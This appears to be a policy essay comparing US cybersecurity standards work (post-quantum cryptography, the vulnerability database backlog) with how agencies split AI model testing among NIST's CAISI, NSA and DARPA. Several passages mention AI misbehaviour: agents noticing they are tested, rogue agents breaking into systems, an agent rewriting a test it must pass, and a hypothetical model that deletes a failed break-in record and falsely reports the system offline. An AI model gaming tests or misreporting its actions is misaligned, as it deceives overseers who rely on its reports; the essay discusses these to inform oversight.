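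#### Deadlines and where they stand

From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must support the algorithms on NSA's list, unless NSA has made an exception. Equipment that can't support them must be removed by the end of 2030, and using the algorithms becomes compulsory at the end of 2031. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a consultant's guide, gives a later deadline of 2033 for operating systems and cloud services.

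Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), sets separate deadlines for civilian agencies. Their most important systems must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order leaves national security systems to NSA, whose director must report on their progress every year. NIST didn't issue its roadmap for putting the standards into use until October 2026, according to Dille (2026).

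Before a commercial product can be used in a national security system, it generally needs both NIST's validation of its cryptography and an evaluation under an NSA programme. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* (Ivezic, 2026) cites an average of 579 days for NIST's validation as of early 2024. Even if NSA adopts a NIST standard within a day, it can still wait more than a year for products to buy. Ivezic sells advice on this transition, but the government evidently sees a problem too, since the June order requires NIST to speed up validation.

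#### A new attack, a month before the deadline

On 16 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of results on lattices, the regular grids of points behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The most important is a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems the two standards rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) followed two weeks later. It found that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. But it also found that if NIST made larger versions of the standards, their security against quantum attacks would grow much more slowly with size than people had thought.

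Invented formulas show how both can be true. Suppose that for a problem of size *n*, the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 10¹⁰⁰ × *n*^(log₂ *n*). At *n* = 256, the old attack needs about 10⁷⁷ steps and the new one about 10¹¹⁹, so the new one is useless. At *n* = 1,000, the old attack needs about 10³⁰¹ and the new one about 10¹³⁰. Neither is practical, but a cryptographer would now worry that someone will shrink the 10¹⁰⁰ factor.

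The government reacted quickly. On 2 December NSA urged faster migration to quantum-resistant encryption. Its advisory put as much weight on being able to replace an algorithm as on the algorithm's strength, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The same day, NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that discoveries from AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. A day later NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, but that cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections.

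NSA's short list looks riskier after this, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on the same kind of lattice. A civilian agency could sign with SLH-DSA, which doesn't use lattices. A national security system can't, though NSA does allow two other lattice-free methods for signing software and firmware. A short list makes it easier to connect systems but leaves fewer replacements if an algorithm is broken. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

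### The vulnerability database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database depends on a hand-off that used to work well. When somebody reports a software flaw, a programme sponsored by CISA gives it a number and publishes a short record, which NIST's database copies within about an hour. Analysts working for NIST then add details, such as how severe the flaw is and which product versions it affects, in a step NIST calls enrichment. A hospital's security software, for example, uses these details to identify which computers need a patch.

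In February 2024 enrichment almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found two causes. The contract for the analysts had lapsed, although NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. CISA had also stopped contributing, after paying nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 budget year, about half the database's funding.

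NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of that September. To do so, it would have had to process about 6,200 records a month, and it has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in early June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST said it put the most dangerous flaws first, but the inspector general checked 226 that attackers were already exploiting and found that NIST took longer than one weekday to process 34 per cent of them.

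CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, which could have fixed the hand-off. It covered nearly all the same details and used the same contractor. But NIST's software couldn't show who had supplied a detail, and NIST didn't want CISA's work to look like its own, so it didn't use that work until it had finished changing the software in March 2025. By the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000, a small sum by government standards. The lost time mattered more, because analysts could have spent it on flaws that nobody had examined.

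In April 2026 NIST announced that it would stop trying to enrich every reported flaw and would concentrate on those with the greatest potential for widespread harm (NIST, 2026). It moved all backlogged flaws published before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but reports had risen by 263 per cent since 2020. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

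The problem has grown since then. The inspector general expected just over 60,000 reports in 2026, but the French technology site Clubic reported more than 100,000 by mid-November and attributed most of the surge to AI. NIST could have enriched fewer than half of them at its record pace. DARPA's competitions helped show that machines can find flaws in bulk, but NIST still relies on people to describe them.

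### Years from start to use

Adding the Cybersecurity Framework gives a useful comparison:

| Result | Work started | Document published | Use began or begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 | February 2014 (1.0 years) | May 2017, compulsory for federal agencies (3.2 years) | 4.2 years |
| AES | September 1997 | November 2001 (4.2 years) | June 2003, allowed for classified information (1.6 years) | 5.8 years |
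| Post-quantum, national security systems | December 2016 | August 2024 (7.6 years) | January 2027, compulsory in new purchases (2.4 years) | 10.0 years |
| Post-quantum, key civilian systems | December 2016 | August 2024 (7.6 years) | End of 2030, compulsory for agreeing on keys (6.4 years) | 14.0 years |

The ciphers took longer than the framework because the main evidence that a cipher is secure is that capable people have spent years failing to break it. The framework only collected existing methods. Many AI assurance methods don't exist yet, so research on AI assurance is more like the work on the ciphers.

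### Can slow standards govern fast models?

In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in November. At that rate, it would have released about 125 models in the time NIST took to choose AES. That pace was unusual, but even a company releasing two models a year would have released eight in that time.

According to the argument from pace, a standard takes years to write and an AI model is out of date in months, so any standard for a model will describe one that people have stopped using. A rule based on the standard would require precautions against old weaknesses and miss new ones. Attackers also adapt even while a model stays the same.

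AES is a counterexample. By 2020 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations of it, and many of the products that contained them must have disappeared since. The standard lasted because it describes a cipher, which doesn't change when a company brings out a new phone. The argument is therefore strong against a standard that lists the proper defences for a particular model, but weak against one for something that changes slowly, such as controlling who can copy a model's weights. Testing falls somewhere in between.

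#### Standardising the test

A standard could specify how to test models without describing any particular model, so it would work equally well for new ones. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of break-in on 2 per cent of its attempts. A tester who runs ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and one who runs 200 has a 98 per cent chance. A company that wanted a reassuring result could stop at ten. A standard that fixed the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and what the tester must report would prevent this.

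This seems to me the best of the replies, but a written method doesn't guarantee consistent results. When the inspector general had pairs of specialists use a detailed industry standard to score the severity of 69 software flaws, the pairs gave identical ratings for only eight. The test was strict, since each rating has several parts and one difference counted as disagreement, and NIST says its own analysts have months of training and double-check their scores. Still, software flaws are much easier to describe than a model's intentions.

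Test methods also become outdated. Once every good model can do all the tasks in a test of hacking skill, the test can't distinguish dangerous models from very dangerous ones. The tasks therefore have to change much more often than the procedure, and somebody has to pay for new ones. Testing also has to be fast, because most AI models would be obsolete before they were certified if they had to wait 579 days, as cryptographic products did.

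#### Documents with an expiry date

Agencies can also publish and withdraw advice quickly. For example, a six-page note on defending AI office assistants against malicious e-mails could expire after six months unless renewed. DARPA and the National Science Foundation already plan to revise the research agenda of their AI Forge programme twice a year.

Publishing quickly leaves less time to find flaws, and Rainbow and SIKE both looked sound for more than four years before researchers broke them. A note that nobody outside the agency has had time to attack deserves less confidence than AES did, and its label should make that clear. Regulators and courts also need stable rules, since a company can hardly redesign its product every six months to suit a new edition. Temporary notes are therefore better suited to advice than to legal duties.

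The agencies' reaction to Anthropic's results suggests how long-lived standards and quick advice can work together. NIST took almost eight years to produce ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but outside experts, NSA and NIST all responded within 17 days after the cryptographers first saw the new attack. They could respond that quickly because the standards were public and other people could examine the mathematics. They would find it harder to judge a claim about a closed model that only its maker could test.

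#### Sharing staff and test sets

If several agencies need to know whether a model can break into a power company's network, they can lend one another specialists and use the same tasks. This would save months, which matters a great deal when the model may be obsolete in half a year. NSA's hardware simulations for AES are a small precedent for this kind of cooperation.

Sharing tasks and specialists has risks. Agencies that rely on the same set of tasks will all miss the problems those tasks don't detect, and if the tasks leak into a model's training data, the test becomes unreliable for every agency. Each agency could keep a few tasks of its own to guard against both. Specialists who move between agencies may also bring one employer's assumptions to the next, which would matter most if NSA lent the most specialists.

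Experience with the vulnerability database suggests that agencies sharing AI test results should first agree on a common format and on how to record which agency ran each test, on which version of the model and with what tools. Although NIST and CISA had public data and the same contractor, NIST took ten months to add a way to name the agency that had done the work.

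## How the United States has divided AI testing and research since 2023

Since 2023, the United States has several times changed which agencies test AI. The work involves four roles: funding research, setting the tests, running them, and deciding what to do about the results.

In cybersecurity, several organisations usually share these roles. Suppose a company wants to sell an encrypted radio to a civilian federal agency. DARPA or the National Science Foundation may have funded some of the research behind it. NIST sets the cryptographic requirements, a private laboratory tests the radio against them, and NIST issues a certificate if it accepts the laboratory's report. The agency then decides whether to buy the radio. If a military command wants it for classified work, NSA has a say too. The requirements are public, so a company whose radio fails can find out why.

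### A civilian institute in the lead

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. Two days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute could not require companies to submit models for testing. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release, and late that year it and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. The institute chose and ran its own tests, and the companies decided what to do about the results.

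Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 divided AI testing by subject. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, and was to test them for dangerous abilities, including help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. NSA was to develop quick classified tests of hacking ability, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. A company could therefore deal mostly with one civilian office, while people with security clearances handled the classified testing.

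The next month the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. NSA was one of the defence members. As chair, the institute could bring specialists together to work on common tests but couldn't order NSA to run one.

This was fairly close to the cybersecurity arrangement. A civilian agency led the work on products that everybody uses, and NSA did the classified part. The main difference was that federal agencies generally cannot buy an encrypted product without NIST's certificate, whereas no sale or release depended on the institute's findings.

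President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. The voluntary tests continued.

### AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept research and testing apart. It gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks and told DARPA to lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. That programme, AI Forge, dates from June 2026.

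DARPA's *AI Forge* programme guide invites university teams to propose short, fast projects. The programme offers them access to models and computing power on the scale that leading AI companies use, which few universities could afford. Many of the research problems came from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

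The problems fall into three areas. Interpretability means understanding why an AI system does what it does. One problem is finding out why an agent fails only after a long series of steps, when the investigator can't see inside the model. Control means keeping a system to what its operator intends, for example by getting it to stop and ask when it is unsure, or by confining an agent that nobody fully trusts. Adversarial robustness means resisting attack.

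As part of its work on control, DARPA also wants tests whose results predict how an agent will perform in real use. Today's tests don't do this reliably, partly because a capable agent may notice that it is being tested. The same problem would undermine a prize for an honest model. AI Forge therefore covers whether a model behaves as intended, which CAISI's official duties hardly mention.

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That argument is more convincing for some of the problems than for others. A company that sells office software has little reason to study how an agent might carry a secret from one classification level to another. But every company that sells agents wants them to follow instructions, and the leading ones already research that. DARPA responds that it wants to make the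 harder problems less risky to work on, until companies are willing to invest in them.

Research funding is arranged in much the same way for AI as for cybersecurity. DARPA also has an obvious partner to adopt its research, since CAISI could use a better test as soon as a university team invented it. But CAISI's position became much weaker in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that gave NSA the main role in testing models for hacking ability. Section 3, on frontier models, put three departments in charge: Treasury, War (acting through NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They had 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers, and had to consult several other officials, including the secretary of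 commerce acting through NIST's director. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

#### The threshold

The classified test measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other War Department officials, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. NIST has a right to comment on the design of the process but not on the threshold.

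Section 3 is slightly ambiguous about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. It requires the departments to determine the threshold and adds that NSA's director shall make "such a determination", which, read strictly, covers only setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the phrase to cover both decisions. This is the more natural reading, because people without access to the classified test could hardly apply it.

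#### The 30 days

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model, and can help choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

The order also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This suggests why the partners come first. If a model is very good at finding flaws, it makes sense for the people who run a water plant to use it before criminals can.

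The final clause of Section 3 bars the government from using that section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

#### What isn't voluntary

A developer can stay out of the framework but can't refuse an NSA assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the agency can assess any AI model and may or may not tell the developer what it found. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The label is involuntary, but the order attaches no legal duties to it, so the harm to a company would depend on how officials, investors and customers reacted.

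A more serious limitation is that the test covers only hacking. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. So would a model with modest hacking skills that regularly lied to its users. CAISI can test for such problems under its agreements with developers, but the order gives those results no official weight.

The order also gave Treasury the lead in forming a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. NSA and CISA advise on it, but that section of the order doesn't name NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database.

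### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

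There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A leak would spoil the tasks, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much less clear, because a hacker would learn little from knowing how long a test takes, how the government protects a company's model during the 30 days, or how a company can dispute a result. NSA publishes its requirements for the commercial firewalls and phones that protect classified systems, so it is used to being open about procedures even when the stakes are high.

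The administration has also asked companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". As of November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report.

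### CAISI's powers, money and troubles

CAISI can test any publicly available model, and it can test other models if the developer agrees. Neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as CAISI's acting director.

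The halt to publication may have done more damage than the changes of director. Officials can still use an unpublished assessment, but a hospital choosing between two models can't, and outside researchers can't check CAISI's methods. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

#### Little say in the decisions

In 2026 the government intervened in the release of three models, despite having no licensing system. The Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Section 3 of the June order doesn't authorise a licence, but it leaves in place the government's powers under other laws.

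CAISI seems to have tested one of the blocked models only days before the model went offline, and Fall briefly took part in technical meetings with Anthropic. According to Transformer, CAISI's findings had little influence on what happened. The decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

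These accounts rely partly on anonymous sources, so the details may be wrong. But they show why it is worth separating running a test from deciding what to do about the result. CAISI was responsible for examining the models, and people without comparable expertise made the decision. This is normal in government, where ministers and secretaries decide on the advice of specialists. The problem here was that the people deciding did not have to ask for CAISI's advice or explain why they had ignored it.

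#### The budget

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, which is less than DARPA's average daily budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for this year at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

Like NIST after the 1987 Act, CAISI has a large job and few people to do it, so it too could come to depend on NSA. It starts from a better position in one respect, since many people in Washington think it has some of the government's best technical staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But the office is small enough that losing a few such people could leave it with very little expertise.

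### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does much the same work as CAISI with far more money. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which includes the loan in CAISI's funding, reports that the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. The two funding comparisons agree fairly well, since the first implies a British budget of about $80 million and the second a little under $90 million.

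Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct power to regulate, but it appears to have more influence because other parts of government use its work. It helps inform regulators and works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director.

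The institutes have agreed to share research and testing, but the British one has more public results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This isn't a fair measure of the quality of their work, because companies choose what to put in these reports and CAISI may have told them about problems privately. Even so, the British results may be the best public source on what government testers have found in American models.

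Some of Britain's advantage would be hard for the United States to copy, because a prime minister with a majority in Parliament can usually get departments to cooperate more easily than a president can get Congress to fund a new agency. Matching the British institute's funding would be easier. On these figures, it would cost about $70 million to $80 million a year more than Congress now provides.

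### The White House moves closer

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal policy and dealing with companies, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

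Clayton has since become known as the administration's AI czar, though the title doesn't put him in charge of setting tests, running them or deciding on releases. The membership of his group probably affects whose advice gets heard. NSA's director works under Clayton on intelligence matters, and DARPA comes under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Commerce Department, which contains NIST and CAISI, has nobody among the four leaders.

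A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear how formal the arrangement is.

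Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit. NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, about the threshold, so officials who report to them may have more influence on it than NIST's director does.

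Britain's experience also suggests that closeness to the head of government isn't bad in itself, since Leung advises the prime minister and the institute's findings still reach the public. Closeness is worse when the results aren't published. Because CAISI can't publish its results, outsiders can't compare them with what the White House decided, ask about any difference, or tell whether anybody has changed a finding.

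### NSA or CAISI?

#### The case for NSA

There is a strong case for having NSA test models' hacking ability. Its staff break into well-defended foreign networks, so they can judge whether an attack that works in a simulation would work on a real power company. They also know about techniques and weaknesses that are still secret. If a model independently discovered one, a tester without access to classified information might not realise how serious it was. NSA already has the secure computers and cleared staff that a secret test requires, whereas CAISI still needs better access to classified computing.

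These advantages matter less outside hacking. NSA has no special knowledge of whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, or of why a programming agent rewrites a test it is supposed to pass. These advantages also don't determine who should set the threshold, because skill at breaking into networks doesn't help anyone judge how much risk the public should accept. NSA both attacks and protects computers, which gives outsiders another reason to want someone else involved.

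#### One agency, two roles

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outsider who could catch a mistake. Suppose, for example, that the secret test has 20 break-ins and the threshold for the label is 12, but a fault in the simulated network makes five of the break-ins impossible. A model that succeeds at 11 of the other 15 escapes the label, although it succeeded at 73 per cent of the possible break-ins. A score of 11 would not alert NSA to the fault, but a second team that built its own copy of the network might find it quickly.

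An agency can sometimes hold two roles without a problem. NIST writes the requirements for the encrypted radio and issues the certificate, but a separate laboratory runs the test, and the company can read the requirements and argue about the result. Under the June order, by contrast, a developer might not even learn that NSA has tested its model.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to have AI models assessed by research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and experience with both AI and security, and they don't take money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with the right clearances would still make the final decision. The group also wants NIST to consult NSA and CISA, then publish the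 criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Outsiders don't currently know why one bank might get early access to a powerful model and its competitor might not.

The proposal would add time and cost, though the centres already have contracts with the Pentagon. They would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays them and includes NSA. This weakness hardly matters for finding a broken simulation, but it matters more in a dispute over whether NSA has set the threshold too high or is keeping a model's abilities secret for its own use. For such disputes, the second team should include people from a different department. Publishing the criteria for partners has no comparable drawback, and the government could do it without revealing anything about the test.

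#### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* proposes making CAISI the federal government's main authority on frontier AI safety. CAISI would first get permanent legal status and funding, more freedom to hire specialists, and access to classified computers. It would then independently evaluate the dangerous abilities and safeguards of the most capable models. Later it could set standards and certify outside assessors. OpenAI particularly wants it to track AI systems' progress in speeding up the development of better AI.

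Under OpenAI's plan, developers rather than CAISI would decide on releases. OpenAI would benefit from this, because it would gain a respected tester whose good results could reassure customers, without the risk that bad results would block a sale. That interest doesn't make the rest of the plan wrong. A single civilian evaluator could cover pathogens and misbehaviour as well as hacking, and companies would deal with one office instead of three departments.

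The main objection to OpenAI's plan is that CAISI isn't ready, which OpenAI largely accepts by making money and staff for CAISI the first step. The plan also assumes that CAISI can be independent. A permanent budget would help, but the White House removed one director within days and stopped the reports within months, and it could do the same to a larger agency unless Congress prevented it.

CAISI and NSA can work together. Under the 2024 memorandum, the civilian institute dealt with developers and NSA ran the classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, which made good use of both agencies' strengths. This arrangement could work again if CAISI had a few staff with security clearances who could repeat NSA's tests, and if someone other than NSA made the final decision on the threshold.

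### Bills in Congress

CAISI exists at the discretion of the executive branch, and a future commerce secretary could abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee worked on in late June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law. The bill would also raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers.

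The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. By the summer the draft had little chance of passing whole, because most Democrats thought it overrode too many state laws. Its sponsors were instead trying to pass parts of it separately.

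Its version of auditing is closer to the cybersecurity arrangement than either the June order or OpenAI's plan is, because a government agency would oversee private testers, as NIST does for encrypted products. The consequences of a bad result again differ, since the developer could read the result and still release the model.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, War or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's main purpose, promoting business, conflicts with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with secrets. Moving CAISI to the War Department would put it alongside NSA and lose much of the benefit of a second opinion. The conflict of interest at Commerce is real, but NIST has had it for over a century and its measurements have generally kept their reputation. CAISI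 seems to need money and the right to publish more urgently than a move to another department.

### One model, two routes

Suppose a company finishes a powerful new model in February 2027. It wants to offer the model to selected banks and utilities on 5 April and to everyone on 3 May. The roles would look like this:

| Role | Under the June order | Under OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research | DARPA and the National Science Foundation, through AI Forge | The same |
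| Setting the test | NSA, CISA and Treasury design it, and NSA's director sets the threshold | CAISI |
| Running the test | Mainly NSA, probably with help from CAISI | CAISI, and later outside assessors that it certifies |
| Deciding on the result | NSA's director decides on the label, and the company decides on release | The company |

Under the order, the company asks in February whether its model is covered. NSA runs the secret test, and the model succeeds at 14 of the 20 break-ins, above the imaginary threshold of 12. The company learns that its model is covered but may not learn its score. It gives the government access on 6 March, the earliest date the 30 days allow, and together they choose the banks and utilities.

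Suppose that on 20 March the government's testers find that the model can shut down a common type of water pump over the internet. They can ask the company to wait, and most companies probably would, but the order gives them no power to stop one that refuses. The Commerce Department could try export controls, as it did with Mythos and Fable, or the White House could call the chief executive, though the public might never learn what the testers found.

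Under OpenAI's plan, the company gives the model to CAISI, either voluntarily or because Congress requires the tests. CAISI tests how much the model helps with pathogens and how strong its safeguards are, as well as its hacking skills. If CAISI has access to NSA's secret knowledge, it may find the problem with the pumps too. If it does, it tells the company and the officials responsible for water systems, and publishes what it safely can once the manufacturer has repaired the pumps. The company can still release the model on 3 May, but a water utility that reads the report can decide not to buy it.

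During the tests, the model also deletes the record of a failed break-in and reports that the system was offline. NSA's testers may notice, but the deletion doesn't change the score because the threshold measures hacking ability. CAISI could report the behavior under OpenAI's plan, but it would have trouble estimating how often the model would do the same at a bank. That is one of the unsolved problems AI Forge is paying universities to work on.

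## Does the argument from cybersecurity to AI hold?

The case for dividing AI assurance among agencies, as the United States divides cybersecurity, rests on an analogy. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The arrangement made computer systems safer.
2. The division of work among agencies was part of the reason.
3. AI assurance is like cybersecurity in the respects that mattered.
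4. Therefore, a similar division would serve AI assurance well.

Each premise holds for only part of what it covers. The first two are most plausible for public cryptography. Whether the third holds depends on which question about an AI model someone wants to answer.

### Did the arrangement make computers safer?

#### The evidence from cryptography

Public cryptography is the best evidence for the first premise. AES, which NIST chose through an open contest, protects bank transactions, online shopping and classified files. After 25 years, no practical attack on the cipher itself is publicly known.

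*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study NIST paid for, estimated that AES produced about $250 billion in benefits and cost NIST $127 million, or $1,976 of benefit for each dollar of cost. The $250 billion covers every sector of the economy with at least ten survey respondents, from agriculture to entertainment, according to a passage reprinted in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Schneier, 2019). The study's most conservative estimate, which NIST also announced, is $29 of benefit for each dollar of cost.

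These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 70, so they are a rough guide at best. In *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018), Schneier, a cryptographer, admitted that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study. Even the low estimate would make AES an excellent investment, but it doesn't measure how many break-ins the cipher prevented.

Attackers steal passwords, trick staff and exploit flaws in software, but they rarely try to break a modern cipher. This suggests that the ciphers work, but also that good ciphers can only partly secure a whole system.

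#### Two large breaches

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, announced that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. The hackers had used a contractor's login details. NIST's catalogue of controls already called for multi-factor authentication, but the office had been slow to require it, and its inspector general had been reporting weaknesses for years. A Homeland Security official told Congress that encrypting the files would not have helped, because the hackers had valid login details.

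The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is more troubling, because it caught customers who were doing what they were supposed to do. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The genuine digital signature proved that the update came from SolarWinds, and customers took that as a sign that it was safe. Neither NSA nor the Department of Homeland Security had raised the alarm when FireEye, a private security company, discovered the attack after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

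#### Almost thirty years on the high-risk list

GAO has listed federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997. It added critical infrastructure to the entry in 2003 and personal data in 2015. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) kept the cybersecurity rating unchanged from 2023. Of the 4,387 recommendations GAO had made since 2010, agencies had not fully carried out 764, or 17 per cent. By August 2025, 515 of 4,310 were open, or 12 per cent, on a slightly different count.

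The rating is less damning than it sounds, because GAO bases it on leadership, capacity, planning, monitoring and progress, not on the number of break-ins. An agency could improve every year and still stay on the list if attackers improved just as fast. However, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) finds that the government isn't keeping pace with the threats.

Most of GAO's recent complaints are about agencies that have good advice and don't follow it. In October 2026 it reported that none of the 24 agencies it audited had fully addressed selected practices for moving to post-quantum cryptography, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). In November it found that agencies also fell short of federal guidance on "zero trust", an approach that checks users and devices repeatedly instead of trusting whoever is already inside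 the network. A presidential order gave staff of the Department of Government Efficiency broad access to agencies' unclassified records. In *DOGE* (2026), GAO concluded that Congress and the public lack assurance that several agencies protected their systems and data. This conclusion is about a lack of evidence that the data was safe, and doesn't establish that any of it leaked.

The first premise is about whether computers became safer. NIST's documents couldn't make them safer unless agencies used them, even though NIST can fairly say that the documents were sound and that it had no power to make agencies use them.

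#### The figures for 2026

According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

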